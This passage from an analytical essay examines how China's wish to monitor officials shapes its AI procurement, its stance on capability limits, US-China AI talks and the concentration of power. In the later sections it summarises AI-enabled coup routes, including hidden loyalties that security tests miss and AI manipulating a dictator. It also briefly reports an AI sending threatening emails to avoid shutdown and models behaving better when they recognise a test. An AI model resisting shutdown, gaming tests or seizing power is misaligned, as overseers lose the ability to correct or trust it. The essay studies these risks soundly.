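Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. For each prefecture (a city with its surrounding counties), the economists compared unrest in one quarter with security purchases in the next. They adjusted for lasting differences between places and for national trends.

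When unrest rose by about 18 events (one standard deviation), purchases rose by roughly 0.7 contracts (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that the police were responding to it.

Something else, such as a factory closure, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the economists used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep a protest from forming but doesn't itself give the police a reason to buy cameras. They predicted unrest from local weather combined with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day, then looked only at the purchases that followed this predicted unrest. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The AI also seems to have helped limit unrest, because weather that usually encouraged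 unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

The second half of the study followed the companies that won the contracts. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of these products were for commercial customers. The increase was larger than after contracts with buyers such as hospitals, schools and banks in the same prefectures. Companies also became three times as likely to begin exporting, though from a low base. The economists found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies.

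A count of products is weak evidence of their quality, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most were small improvements. They infer the political motive from the timing of the unrest, since no contract states it. They also say they are not claiming that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation.

Their suggestion that suppliers gain from reusing government data in commercial products is disputed. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, examined contracts, company documents and regulations, and found tight restrictions on such reuse. Companies often rely on public, artificial or their own data instead. This makes the data explanation less convincing, but the extra software still needs explaining, and a large police contract also brings suppliers money and experience.

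The study's security buyers include police departments, border control, domestic stability offices and city management units, but it has no category for discipline inspectors. Demand for watching citizens shaped this industry, and the study's data end before large language models became important.

Pressure on officials may still have played a part. A local leader whose superiors judge him by public order has a personal reason to buy cameras after a protest. If that motive contributed to the purchases, Beijing's control over its officials increased demand for surveillance of the public, even though the cameras weren't pointed at officials. Beraja and colleagues did not test this.

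Demand from discipline inspectors could in principle help suppliers in the same way. Software that finds rigged tenders resembles software that finds insurance fraud, so a company might develop it for inspectors and then sell it to insurers. Researchers could test this by repeating the study with corruption scandals in place of protests and discipline bodies in place of police.

### Does Beijing want general AI?

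The answer matters because a government that wants AI in every factory can do much with existing models. But a government that wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, has to keep improving the most advanced "frontier" models.

Many observers think China mainly wants to apply AI widely. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes its officials as "laser-focused" on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer. The five-year plan mentions general AI only in a single phrase about exploring pathways towards it. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which doesn't imply matching human abilities. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, points out that the government's annual work report for 2026 didn't use the term. She concludes that Beijing sees general AI as worth researching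 but not urgent.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that frontier research and wide application are two parts of one strategy rather than alternatives. In Johnson's view, applications bring growth and public support, while research brings control over the underlying technology. In 2018, Xi urged scientists to explore AI's uncharted areas. The Beijing city government and two national ministries backed an institute for general AI, founded in 2020. Anhui province then adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in 2025 Shanghai set up a program that divided general AI into fields such as brain-inspired and embodied intelligence.

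Not all of these programs show that the leadership expects human-level AI. Local officials often adopt fashionable terms to attract money, and the competitions Johnson describes in Anhui and Inner Mongolia were about applications. The numerical targets in AI Plus measure how widely people adopt devices and agents, so China could meet them without building a more capable model than it has now, although Johnson interprets AI Plus as making a form of general AI a national benchmark.

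Johnson's argument that Beijing can pursue both is stronger. The five-year plan, published five months after his article, mentions general AI, more efficient training methods and studies for very large computing clusters. Observers disagree about the plan's tone. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies, while Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's language on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models. Beijing seems to support frontier research while making more detailed promises about application.

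### Which AI does the motive explain?

The wish to monitor officials explains some applications well, such as Zhejiang's alert system and Wuhan's search for fake repairs. It probably also adds to support for projects with several purposes, such as shared government databases and satellite monitoring of farmland, although Beijing would want many of those anyway.

These applications are a small part of what China hopes to gain from AI. Zhejiang, with roughly a twentieth of China's population, recovered 1.41 billion yuan in about four years. At that rate, the whole country would recover about 7 billion yuan a year. The head of the planning agency has cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, over 1,400 times as much. The comparison leaves out the thefts that monitoring deters and the political value of obedient officials, which could matter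 more to Xi than the money. Still, an economic planner would have reason to support AI even if it did nothing to catch thieves.

The wish to monitor officials explains much less about China's support for frontier models. Most discipline systems match records using rules that people wrote, and the CCDI has been cautious about language models. Inspectors who want a language model can download one that a company built for other customers, as those in Suihua did with DeepSeek. Inspectors therefore benefit from frontier research without paying for it. Competition with American companies, fear of losing access to foreign chips and the hope of faster growth give Beijing more direct reasons to support that research.

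The wish to monitor officials could plausibly give a ruler a reason to pursue frontier AI, because checking officials' judgment as well as their accounts would require far more capable AI than today's record matching, perhaps even general AI. None of the plans lists this as a reason for frontier research. Leaders might have this aim without publishing it, but its absence from the plans isn't evidence that they do.

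The discipline bodies' own budgets and contracts would be better evidence, especially if they showed the CCDI paying to train large models rather than adapting existing ones. It would also help to know whether the CCDI has any say in who receives scarce computing power. For now, the documents and purchases suggest that the wish to monitor officials affects what some government offices do with AI, but there is little sign that it affects how powerful Beijing wants AI to become.

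## Does the wish to monitor officials make Beijing more open to limits on AI?

Capability restraint means deliberately limiting how powerful AI systems become or how fast they improve. A government can do this alone or by agreement with a rival. China already has many rules on what AI may say, but a cap on capabilities would be a different kind of commitment. Its leaders would weigh such a cap against what they hope to gain from better AI.

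The wish to monitor officials could make Beijing more or less open to limits on AI. Inspectors may need so little AI that a cap would hardly affect them, or a ruler may want AI so capable that any cap would get in his way. A ruler who distrusts his subordinates may distrust AI too. Subordinates who hide bad news may also hide AI accidents or breaches of an agreement to limit AI. Only the argument about distrusting AI has clear advocates in print. The others are mainly inferred from evidence on how monitoring works.

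### Inspectors can manage with old software

Most of the systems that catch Chinese officials would keep working if the capabilities of new AI models were capped. Zhejiang's alerts come from rules that people wrote, air monitors need no AI, and the inspectors in Suihua used an existing language model.

Better models would also bring diminishing returns. In the earlier example, an official stays honest once the chance of discovery exceeds 0.2. If today's software raises it to 0.5, a better model that raises it to 0.6 makes no difference to that official. Some officials with more to gain from lying would need the extra deterrence, but a ruler who wants honest accounts gets much of the benefit from the early improvements.

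A ban on training more powerful models would hinder inspectors little, because they could keep using the ones they have. A limit on the number of chips might hinder them more if they wanted a language model to read every contract in the country, though matching names across two lists takes very little computing.

A cap on AI would do little to hinder inspectors, which removes one objection to it but doesn't give Beijing a reason to want it. The wish to monitor officials explains little of China's support for frontier models, so most of that support would remain even if older software met the need. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, wrote in the party journal *Qiushi* in May 2026 that Xi regards faster development of AI as a "strategic question" for the country.

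### A ruler who wants machines to judge officials

Matching records can show that a village leased out its land too cheaply, but not whether a mayor backed the right industry. A leader who wanted AI to judge such decisions, or to make them in the mayor's place, would gain from each advance in the technology and so have a reason to resist a cap on it.

Part of this argument comes from Yuval Harari's suggestion that AI could turn centralized information into an advantage. He repeats the suggestion in an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, but does not say that dictators would therefore oppose limits.

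If Beijing did have this motive, an agreement would be harder to reach than if military rivalry were the only obstacle. Military advantages cancel out when both sides have them, but a better way to supervise officials is useful to Beijing whatever the Americans have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing values the next generation of AI at 10 for supervising officials and counts the risk of accidents as a loss of 5. If both countries build it, the military gains cancel and Beijing gets 10 − 5 = 5. If neither does, Beijing gets 0, so it prefers that both build. Without the benefit for supervision, Beijing would get −5 if both built it, so it would prefer that neither did.

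The wish for economic growth also makes Beijing less open to limits on AI, since Chinese factories can benefit from better AI even if American ones do too. Beijing expects far more from growth than from monitoring officials, so the wish to monitor them would only add to an existing obstacle.

There is also little evidence that Chinese leaders want machines to take over this kind of judgment. The CCDI has been cautious about language models, and PLA Daily insists that commanders must make the final decision. A July 2026 commentary in *Qiushi* has a title that translates as "Let technology always be a human tool". Leaders might change their minds if AI became much better at judging policy, but on present evidence this argument fits a possible future ruler better than the current one.

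### An agent that nobody can punish

Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Such states use threats and appeals to loyalty to keep people obedient, and Veitch expects neither to work on autonomous AI agents. The police can't jail a program or frighten it into a confession, and any loyalty it displays is simulated. It can also move or copy itself much faster than a human conspirator can flee.

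Harari reaches a similar conclusion from history. He says that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but all of them had to fear subordinates who might overthrow them or turn them into puppets. An autocrat who gives AI too much power could become its puppet. An AI trying to take over the United States would have to get past Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, while in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

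Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had warned senior officials in China that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Communist Party's power, according to the South China Morning Post. He said he thought the point had "resonated".

In the earlier model of lying, if nobody can punish an AI, the penalty F is zero, and the AI lies whenever T, what it loses by telling the truth, is above zero. But an AI has no career to protect, so T may also be zero, in which case it has no reason to lie. Veitch's and Harari's worry therefore applies to AI systems that acquire aims of their own that honesty would hinder.

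People can also control software without punishing it. Even if AI is harder to deter than a person, it is in some ways easier to check. Developers can retrain a model, shut it down, or test copies of it in thousands of invented situations. A ruler can't do any of this with a general. These methods are imperfect, partly because a capable model might recognize a test and behave better than usual.

Distrust of AI doesn't necessarily lead rulers to limit its capabilities, either. Neither Veitch nor Harari predicts that dictators will agree to a cap, and Veitch expects them to try to align AI with their values before they discover how little control they have. A wary ruler could keep AI away from sensitive decisions, or use models from competing companies to check each other, much as Beijing keeps rival security agencies. Those precautions would restrict how the government uses AI, but not how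 capable it becomes. Similarly, Xi distrusted his generals enough to purge most of the Central Military Commission, but he kept strengthening the army they led.

### Accidents that nobody reports

Any agreement to limit AI would depend on what happens inside laboratories and data centers, where leaders see very little directly. A laboratory that lost control of a model, or trained one beyond an agreed limit, would have reasons to keep quiet, as officials in Wuhan did about the new coronavirus in 2019. Disclosure would put at risk its funding and the reputation of the city that had subsidized it.

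News of an accident might have to pass through the company, the city and a ministry, any of which could stop it. Beijing could make this worse by punishing laboratories harshly for accidents, which raises T. Punishing only laboratories that hid accidents would instead raise F and encourage laboratories to report.

Strong monitoring could help Beijing enforce limits on AI. Training the most powerful models takes many chips and a great deal of electricity, and instruments can record both. If the central government controlled the meters at large data centers, the readings could go straight to Beijing, as air pollution readings do. But a meter would not show whether the chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need computer logs, which the company keeps and could falsify.

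So a government that monitors its subordinates well is better able to keep a promise, if it wants to. It is also better able to break one in secret. Suppose Beijing ran a forbidden project with 200 staff, each with a 1 percent chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If close surveillance of the staff cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, it would be

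1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Foreign governments rely partly on such leaks to detect cheating. Monitoring that helped Beijing catch a disobedient laboratory would also make it harder for Washington to detect violations by the Chinese government, unless the agreement gave outsiders their own access to the meters and logs.

These are inferences from how Chinese officials have handled epidemics and pollution, and AI laboratories may behave differently. Their researchers publish and compete for international attention, which gives outsiders some way to check their work. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the American company Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. This comparison is reassuring about the tests a laboratory chooses to publish,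 but the laboratory could still leave accidents unreported.

### Xi on losing control of AI

Chinese leaders' language about AI risk became stronger in 2026. China's *Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" alongside unprecedented opportunities. On July 8, 2026, Xi told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

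Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he asked how people could "get along with thinking machines" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, identified the speech as Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" over AI specifically. In January he had used the phrase about future technologies in general.

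One would expect this from a ruler who distrusts AI as Veitch and Harari think he should. But his list of measures contains no cap on capabilities, and in the same speech he promoted the AI Plus program and encouraged open-source development. Nobody can recall a model once a company has released it for anyone to download, so a leader whose main fear was losing control of AI would probably be more hesitant to encourage it. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the forum, expects stricter testing before release. She also thinks the popularity of open Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology.

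Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered the forum a simpler explanation for the change in tone, unrelated to monitoring officials. According to Lu, leaders treated the dangers of the most advanced AI as distant when Chinese models lagged behind. The dangers seem closer now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, and a government that wants to lead on AI abroad has to show that it takes those dangers seriously. Arcesati doubted that Chinese leaders share the worry, common among Western safety researchers, that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend.

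### What China's skeptics are skeptical about

Some prominent Chinese scientists do share that worry. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes Turing Award winner Andrew Yao on the "existential risks" of large language models. Yao cited an AI that tried to avoid a shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences fears that general AI will surpass human intelligence.

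Most of the doubts Fu collected are more ordinary. The labor economist Cai Fang warns that the benefits of automation don't reach workers as jobs. Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, thinks people exaggerate isolated successes. The chief engineer of China's internet regulator said large models were still far from being useful production tools. Economists see little sign that AI has raised national productivity. People who think AI is overhyped may want the state to spend less on it, but they have no particular reason to want a treaty that stops it from becoming too powerful. Some of these judgments date from 2025 or earlier, when the models were much weaker.

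Xi has sounded skeptical too. At a conference on cities in July 2025, he complained that officials always proposed the same few projects, in AI, computing power and electric cars, and questioned whether all of China's provinces needed them. He was objecting to local leaders who copy each other's projects to look modern, which is another example of the principal-agent problem. Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said such duplication could leave "a tangle of bad debts". Since Xi's list included electric cars, his remark was hardly a warning about dangerous AI.

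Distrust of officials therefore leads Beijing to restrain some AI spending, but this won't necessarily slow the development of the best models. If Guangxi stops building data centers it doesn't need, more chips may be available for the leading laboratories.

### A quiet debate is weak evidence of consent

The public seems less skeptical than the experts. In a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 percent of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Lawfare, 2026), Yaqiu Wang warns against taking such figures at face value.

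Wang, a human rights researcher, describes how the state limits what people can say. Censors removed articles about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticized facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned about a proposed national cyber ID. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. Independent unions and digital rights groups, which might organize opposition, hardly exist.

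A lack of criticism could mean either that people approve of AI or that they are afraid to criticize it. Survey respondents may still have been partly sincere. Wang herself writes that many Chinese users happily adopt AI tools that are cheap and useful, and people can complain in public about scams and job losses. The authorities are much less tolerant of criticism of the state's own surveillance.

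Officials under surveillance have even less room to object than law professors do. An official who says that an anti-corruption system is unfair, or that its data are false, risks looking guilty. Beijing may therefore hear little from the people who know best how the monitoring works in practice.

Wang expects this to give Beijing a more unified position than Washington in international negotiations. That may help China sign an agreement quickly, but it also means that no independent Chinese newspaper or campaign group could press the government to keep its word.

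### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China have so far produced channels for communication but no limits on AI. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made little progress. According to Singer, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

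When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Wang describes this as an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails". Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that neither government had signed anything by September.

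*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump just before Xi's state visit to Washington that month. During the visit, they agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought such arrangements could keep disputes from escalating. Each government can use the channel to share only the incidents it knows about and chooses to disclose.

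Xi told Trump that their countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi looked more cautious by comparison. But he risked little by calling for safeguards when the US was unlikely to accept binding ones, so the exchange is weak evidence of what China would give up.

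In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's more general point that the two countries should guard against safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions.

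Other evidence suggests that China is reluctant to accept limits. It declined to endorse a blueprint for responsible military AI in Seoul in 2024, and both China and the United States stayed out of a similar declaration in early 2026 (Wang, 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*). Asia Times (2026) reported that in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A leader who believed that would see an American proposal for a cap as an attempt to hold China back.

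None of these statements mentions supervising officials as a reason for or against limits. They fit the view that Beijing is both worried about AI accidents and competing with Washington, regardless of what it thinks of its officials.

### Control by whom?

The phrase "human control" does not specify which humans are in control. Arcesati points out that "controllable", a common word in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before Xi's Shanghai speech, seemed to her to favor a broad definition that includes preserving human judgment and power. Wang argues that Beijing regards ideological control and regime security as central to "AI safety".

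A central government that distrusts its subordinates would want its own inspectors to control the AI that monitors them, and could defend that arrangement as keeping AI under human control. Suppose an AI system flags a county's accounts as false. The county's party secretary might be able to delete the alert, the company that built the system might be able to switch it off, and a central inspector might be able to overrule both. A human is in control in each case, but if the party secretary makes the final decision, he can stop Beijing from learning what he wants to hide.

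Rules of this kind could prevent some dangers. An AI that can't fire a missile or jail an official without a person's approval is safer than one that can, if the person has accurate information and time to think. But the rules could also justify closer supervision of everyone below the center who uses AI, including engineers and local officials.

Washington and Beijing could both promise to keep AI under human control and still race to build more powerful models, because a person can be nominally in charge of a model however powerful it is. To restrain capabilities, an agreement would have to limit something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, and specify whose inspectors may check it.

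## How monitored officials could concentrate power

An agreement to keep AI under human control could still leave all of that control with one person. AI-enabled concentration of power occurs when AI lets one person or a small group rule with less cooperation from others. Monitoring officials could have this effect in a way that monitoring the public does not, because officials are the people whose cooperation a ruler needs most.

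### Why rulers share power

Rulers need other people to collect taxes and guard prisoners. These people can refuse an order, delay it until it no longer matters, or leak it to those it would harm. They can also demand something in return for obeying, defect to a rival, or conspire to replace the ruler. Most never do any of this, but a ruler who knows they could has a reason not to provoke them.

The political scientist Milan Svolik distinguishes two problems that every dictator faces: authoritarian control, which means keeping the public from rebelling, and power-sharing, which means keeping the peace with the allies who help the dictator rule. In Svolik's account, allies keep their share of power only while they can credibly threaten to remove a ruler who takes too much. Such threats are hard to make credible because a failed plot can be fatal and allies often can't see what the ruler is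 doing. Regular meetings of a party council help by revealing the ruler's moves and letting the allies respond together. Monitoring that reports only to the ruler instead reveals the allies' moves to the ruler and makes it harder for them to respond together.

Suppose a ruler wants to take away powers held by 20 ministers and values those powers at 30. He loses 1 for each minister he replaces, so if he can dismiss them one at a time, he loses 20 in total and goes ahead. If all 20 would resign together, he would lose 50 and so leaves them alone, which means the ministers' power depends on their ability to act together.

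Officials also draw power from what they know. Egorov and Sonin (2026) point out in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that a ruler who relies on a subordinate's private knowledge is in effect sharing power with that subordinate. If only one minister knows whether the banks are sound, that minister has a say in banking policy whatever his title.

Rulers' principal-agent problem is most acute with soldiers and police. Feldstein (2019), in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, explains that a force that can crush a ruler's opponents can also turn on the ruler, so a regime becomes more vulnerable as it relies more on that force. Feldstein expects AI to ease this problem because automated surveillance needs fewer human agents.

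### Catching disobedience

Much resistance by officials works only while it stays hidden, so an official who deliberately loses a file or warns a family before the police arrive has to look obedient. Software that logs every document and approval can show who delayed an order and who opened it before it leaked. Gong Bihan has proposed warnings about approvals that go through unusually fast, and these would need little change to flag orders that officials carry out unusually slowly.

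Better detection mainly stops officials from quietly delaying orders or leaking information. It helps less against open refusal, which the ruler can already see but may be unable to punish. He can replace five of a city's 100 prosecutors if they refuse to charge a critic of the government, but if 60 refuse, the courts stop working. Early detection can still help if it lets him remove the first few before others join them.

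### Keeping officials apart

Suppose 30 of those prosecutors think the case is unjust, but each will refuse only if at least 20 colleagues do the same. If they can talk freely, all 30 refuse. But if they fear that a message or a dinner will attract attention, nobody asks the others and nobody refuses. Monitoring can therefore end collective bargaining without identifying any dissenters.

In one version of Egorov and Sonin's model, a betrayal succeeds only if two advisers both lie, because a single honest warning saves the ruler. Each adviser needs a larger reward to take that risk, so the ruler can safely appoint more capable people. A ruler who keeps his advisers from trusting one another may therefore end up with better ones.

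Officials have to talk to each other to do their jobs, however, so plotting is hard to distinguish from ordinary work. They also adapt to surveillance, which Margaret Roberts described to Truex as a game of cat and mouse in which people work out what the government can detect and do something else. Security officers should be better at this than most citizens, since some of them run the surveillance systems.

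### Doing without officials

A ruler who can detect every refusal still needs people to carry out orders. In an essay that Truex quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that "the need to have humans carry out their orders" limits today's autocracies, because people are only willing to be so inhumane. He thinks AI-enabled autocracies would not have that limit.

Replacing only some officers with AI could still help a ruler suppress peaceful protests. Suppose only one officer in 50 would fire on a peaceful crowd. A ruler who needs 1,000 such officers would have to find them among 50,000. If machines did most of the work and he needed only 20, a force of 1,000 would contain enough, and he would no longer depend on the typical officer's willingness to fire.

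China is a long way from this. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the party's social control still rests on neighborhood committees, local cadres and community police stations. The grid workers in Han Zhang's two-layer panopticon carry tracking phones, but they still have to knock on doors. Feldstein's main example is Xinjiang, where the state has detained a million or more Muslims. There it combined AI with tens of thousands of security agents in police stations every few hundred feet, which weakens his claim about needing fewer people. Feldstein replies that similar control would have cost even more without AI.

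People can also stop acting as a restraint while they still have the job, if they have too little time to object. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza. The military said that analysts checked each target against international law. Investigative reports found that analysts trying to meet performance standards spent only 20 seconds on each target, confirming that the target was male.

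### AI-enabled coups

The most detailed warning about replacing people comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*. They argue that seizing power has always required the help of many people, and that AI more capable than humans could remove that requirement. They describe three routes:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
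- The builders of an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that security tests fail to find.
- A few officials or executives could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in established democracies. In a dictatorship the ruler already holds office, so replacing staff matters most. A leader who shares power with colleagues could come to rule alone without using military force.

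Zhejiang's corruption alerts fall far short of this, since they replace some of the work of auditors and none of the work of soldiers. But a monitoring system that records every approval, along with the documents behind it, also shows in detail how officials do their jobs, and developers could use those records to train AI to do the same jobs.

A ruler who took this path would come to depend on the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to keep it in check. An AI that had its own aims and that nobody could punish would then be well placed to take power.

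### Why insiders matter

A ruler who uses cameras to watch the public still depends on people to monitor the footage and make arrests. Monitoring or replacing those people reduces that dependence. It also takes power from ministers, generals and party secretaries, many of whom have misused it. They attract little sympathy, which may be one reason the subject gets less attention than surveillance of citizens.

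Insiders can protect other people without meaning to. A general who refuses to fire on a crowd because he fears a trial under the next government saves as many lives as one who refuses on principle.

Insiders now seem to be less of a threat to autocrats, judging by Feldstein's figures. Coups accounted for 48.6 percent of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988, but only 13 percent between 1989 and 2017. Popular revolts and election defeats became the most common causes, and Feldstein concludes that the public may now be the gravest threat to dictators. On that view, monitoring insiders would remove a check that has already weakened.

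But insiders help decide how revolts and elections end. A crowd is much more likely to bring down a ruler if soldiers refuse to shoot, and a ruler can lose an election only if officials count the votes and act on the result. The figures also cover only rulers who fell, so they can't measure how often a ruler dropped a plan because his generals would have objected.

### How repression leads to bad advice

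Fear of insiders also makes rulers govern badly. Egorov and Sonin model a ruler who is in real danger with probability q. A burdensome precaution always keeps the ruler in power. Without it, the ruler survives only if there is no danger. The ruler decides whether to take the precaution by relying on an adviser, who judges the danger correctly with probability θ (theta), a measure of the adviser's competence.

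An adviser who sees danger can keep quiet about it, because a rival has offered a reward R if the ruler falls. If the adviser has misread the situation, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and imposes a punishment π. An honest adviser receives a wage w. The adviser lies when

R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π).

The right-hand side shrinks as θ grows, so a smaller reward is enough to make a more able adviser betray the ruler. More able advisers can be confident that the danger is real and the ruler will fall. A less able adviser might be wrong, and would then be punished by a ruler who was never in danger.

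The table uses invented numbers. The ruler is in danger 20 percent of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 9. Rivals make larger offers less often.

| Adviser | Reads the danger correctly | Reward needed to buy a lie | Chance that the offer is large enough | Ruler's chance of falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able official | 80% | more than 11 | 11% | 5.8% |
| Abler official | 90% | more than 5.4 | 34% | 8.1% |
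| AI that no rival can bribe | 90% | no reward works | 0% | 2.0% |

The more capable official leads the ruler to take fewer precautions, which saves money, but that official is also more dangerous. A ruler who would retire comfortably after losing power might accept that risk, but one who expects to be executed would choose the less capable official.

Repression raises the stakes of losing power. Killing a defeated opponent reduces the chance of another challenge, but it also gives the ruler a reputation for killing, and whoever overthrows the ruler will then see them as too dangerous to spare. The ruler therefore appoints loyal but less able people, and policy gets worse. Egorov and Sonin call the result a "degenerate autocracy".

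The model always has an outcome in which every ruler represses, because a ruler who expects to be killed regardless gains nothing by showing mercy. Under some conditions, it also has a peaceful outcome, in which losers survive and rulers can risk having able advisers.

Egorov and Sonin apply this to Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Over his years in power, Putin relied more and more on old personal connections and gave high posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign policy experts who didn't fully support it. The case illustrates the model but does not test it. They acknowledge that disasters like this one came from poor advice, not treason.

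### Competence without disloyalty

A ruler with an AI adviser might no longer have to choose between competence and loyalty, however high the stakes. In the table's last row, the AI detects danger no better than the abler official, but the ruler's chance of falling drops from 8.1 to 2 percent because no rival can bribe it to stay silent.

Everyone would share some of the benefits. A ruler who understood that an invasion would fail might not order it. AI could also improve the advice human officials give, because lies are less likely to work if the ruler has a second, independent source.

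But Egorov and Sonin describe bad advice as an opportunity cost of repression, since a ruler who kills opponents ends up with worse subordinates and a greater chance of a fatal mistake. An AI adviser that prevented a foolish war could also make it safer to execute rivals, because it would remove much of this drawback. A ruler with almost no chance of falling would have little to fear from a reputation for killing and would still benefit from having fewer challengers.

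AI that strengthens repression without improving advice would be worse. In the model, more effective repression makes the peaceful outcome possible under fewer conditions. It also leads rulers who repress to choose less able subordinates. A state that used AI mainly to hunt for disloyal officials could become more brutal and less well informed.

Egorov and Sonin do not discuss AI, so these are inferences from their model. The last row of the table is a best case because it assumes that the AI has good data and that a rival can't bribe the engineer who maintains it.

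### Regimes that outlive their rulers

Dictatorships often soften when the dictator dies. In his 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or just unlucky. In highlights on the blog Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's.

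Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity", because a regime lasts only if its successors believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must let future leaders learn from them or fall behind, but what those leaders learn may weaken their belief in the regime. Caplan therefore sees the greatest technological danger in anything that helps solve the problem of succession. He sees the greatest political danger in movement toward a world government, because a regime with no freer rivals could isolate its future leaders without falling behind.

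*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists technologies that might help a totalitarian regime last, such as ones that extend leaders' lives or give them better ways to exclude or remove officials who are not true believers. It adds that AI systems do not die, so a regime might use them to keep its policies unchanged for a very long time.

Loyalty testing seems the weakest part of this argument. Officials can easily fake the visible behavior on which scores are based. Choosing an heir is also harder than choosing a county official, because the test would have to predict what someone will do once nobody is left to punish him. Nikita Khrushchev served Stalin loyally for decades, then denounced him three years after Stalin died. A test of Khrushchev's conduct under Stalin would probably have found nothing wrong, and he might not have known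 then what he would later do.

Better monitoring could still prevent change by helping a ruler remove people who are already under suspicion. Mao purged Deng but let him live, and Egorov and Sonin list Deng among leaders who returned to power after a fall. China's change of course after Mao depended partly on Deng, whom the system had already identified as unreliable. A ruler who could keep such people out more easily and thoroughly, and for good, would leave his successors fewer alternatives.

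AI that carried out a dead ruler's instructions would avoid the problem of choosing an heir, but it would still need people to maintain it and stop others from changing the instructions, and those people would become the new insiders.

### Power for the operators

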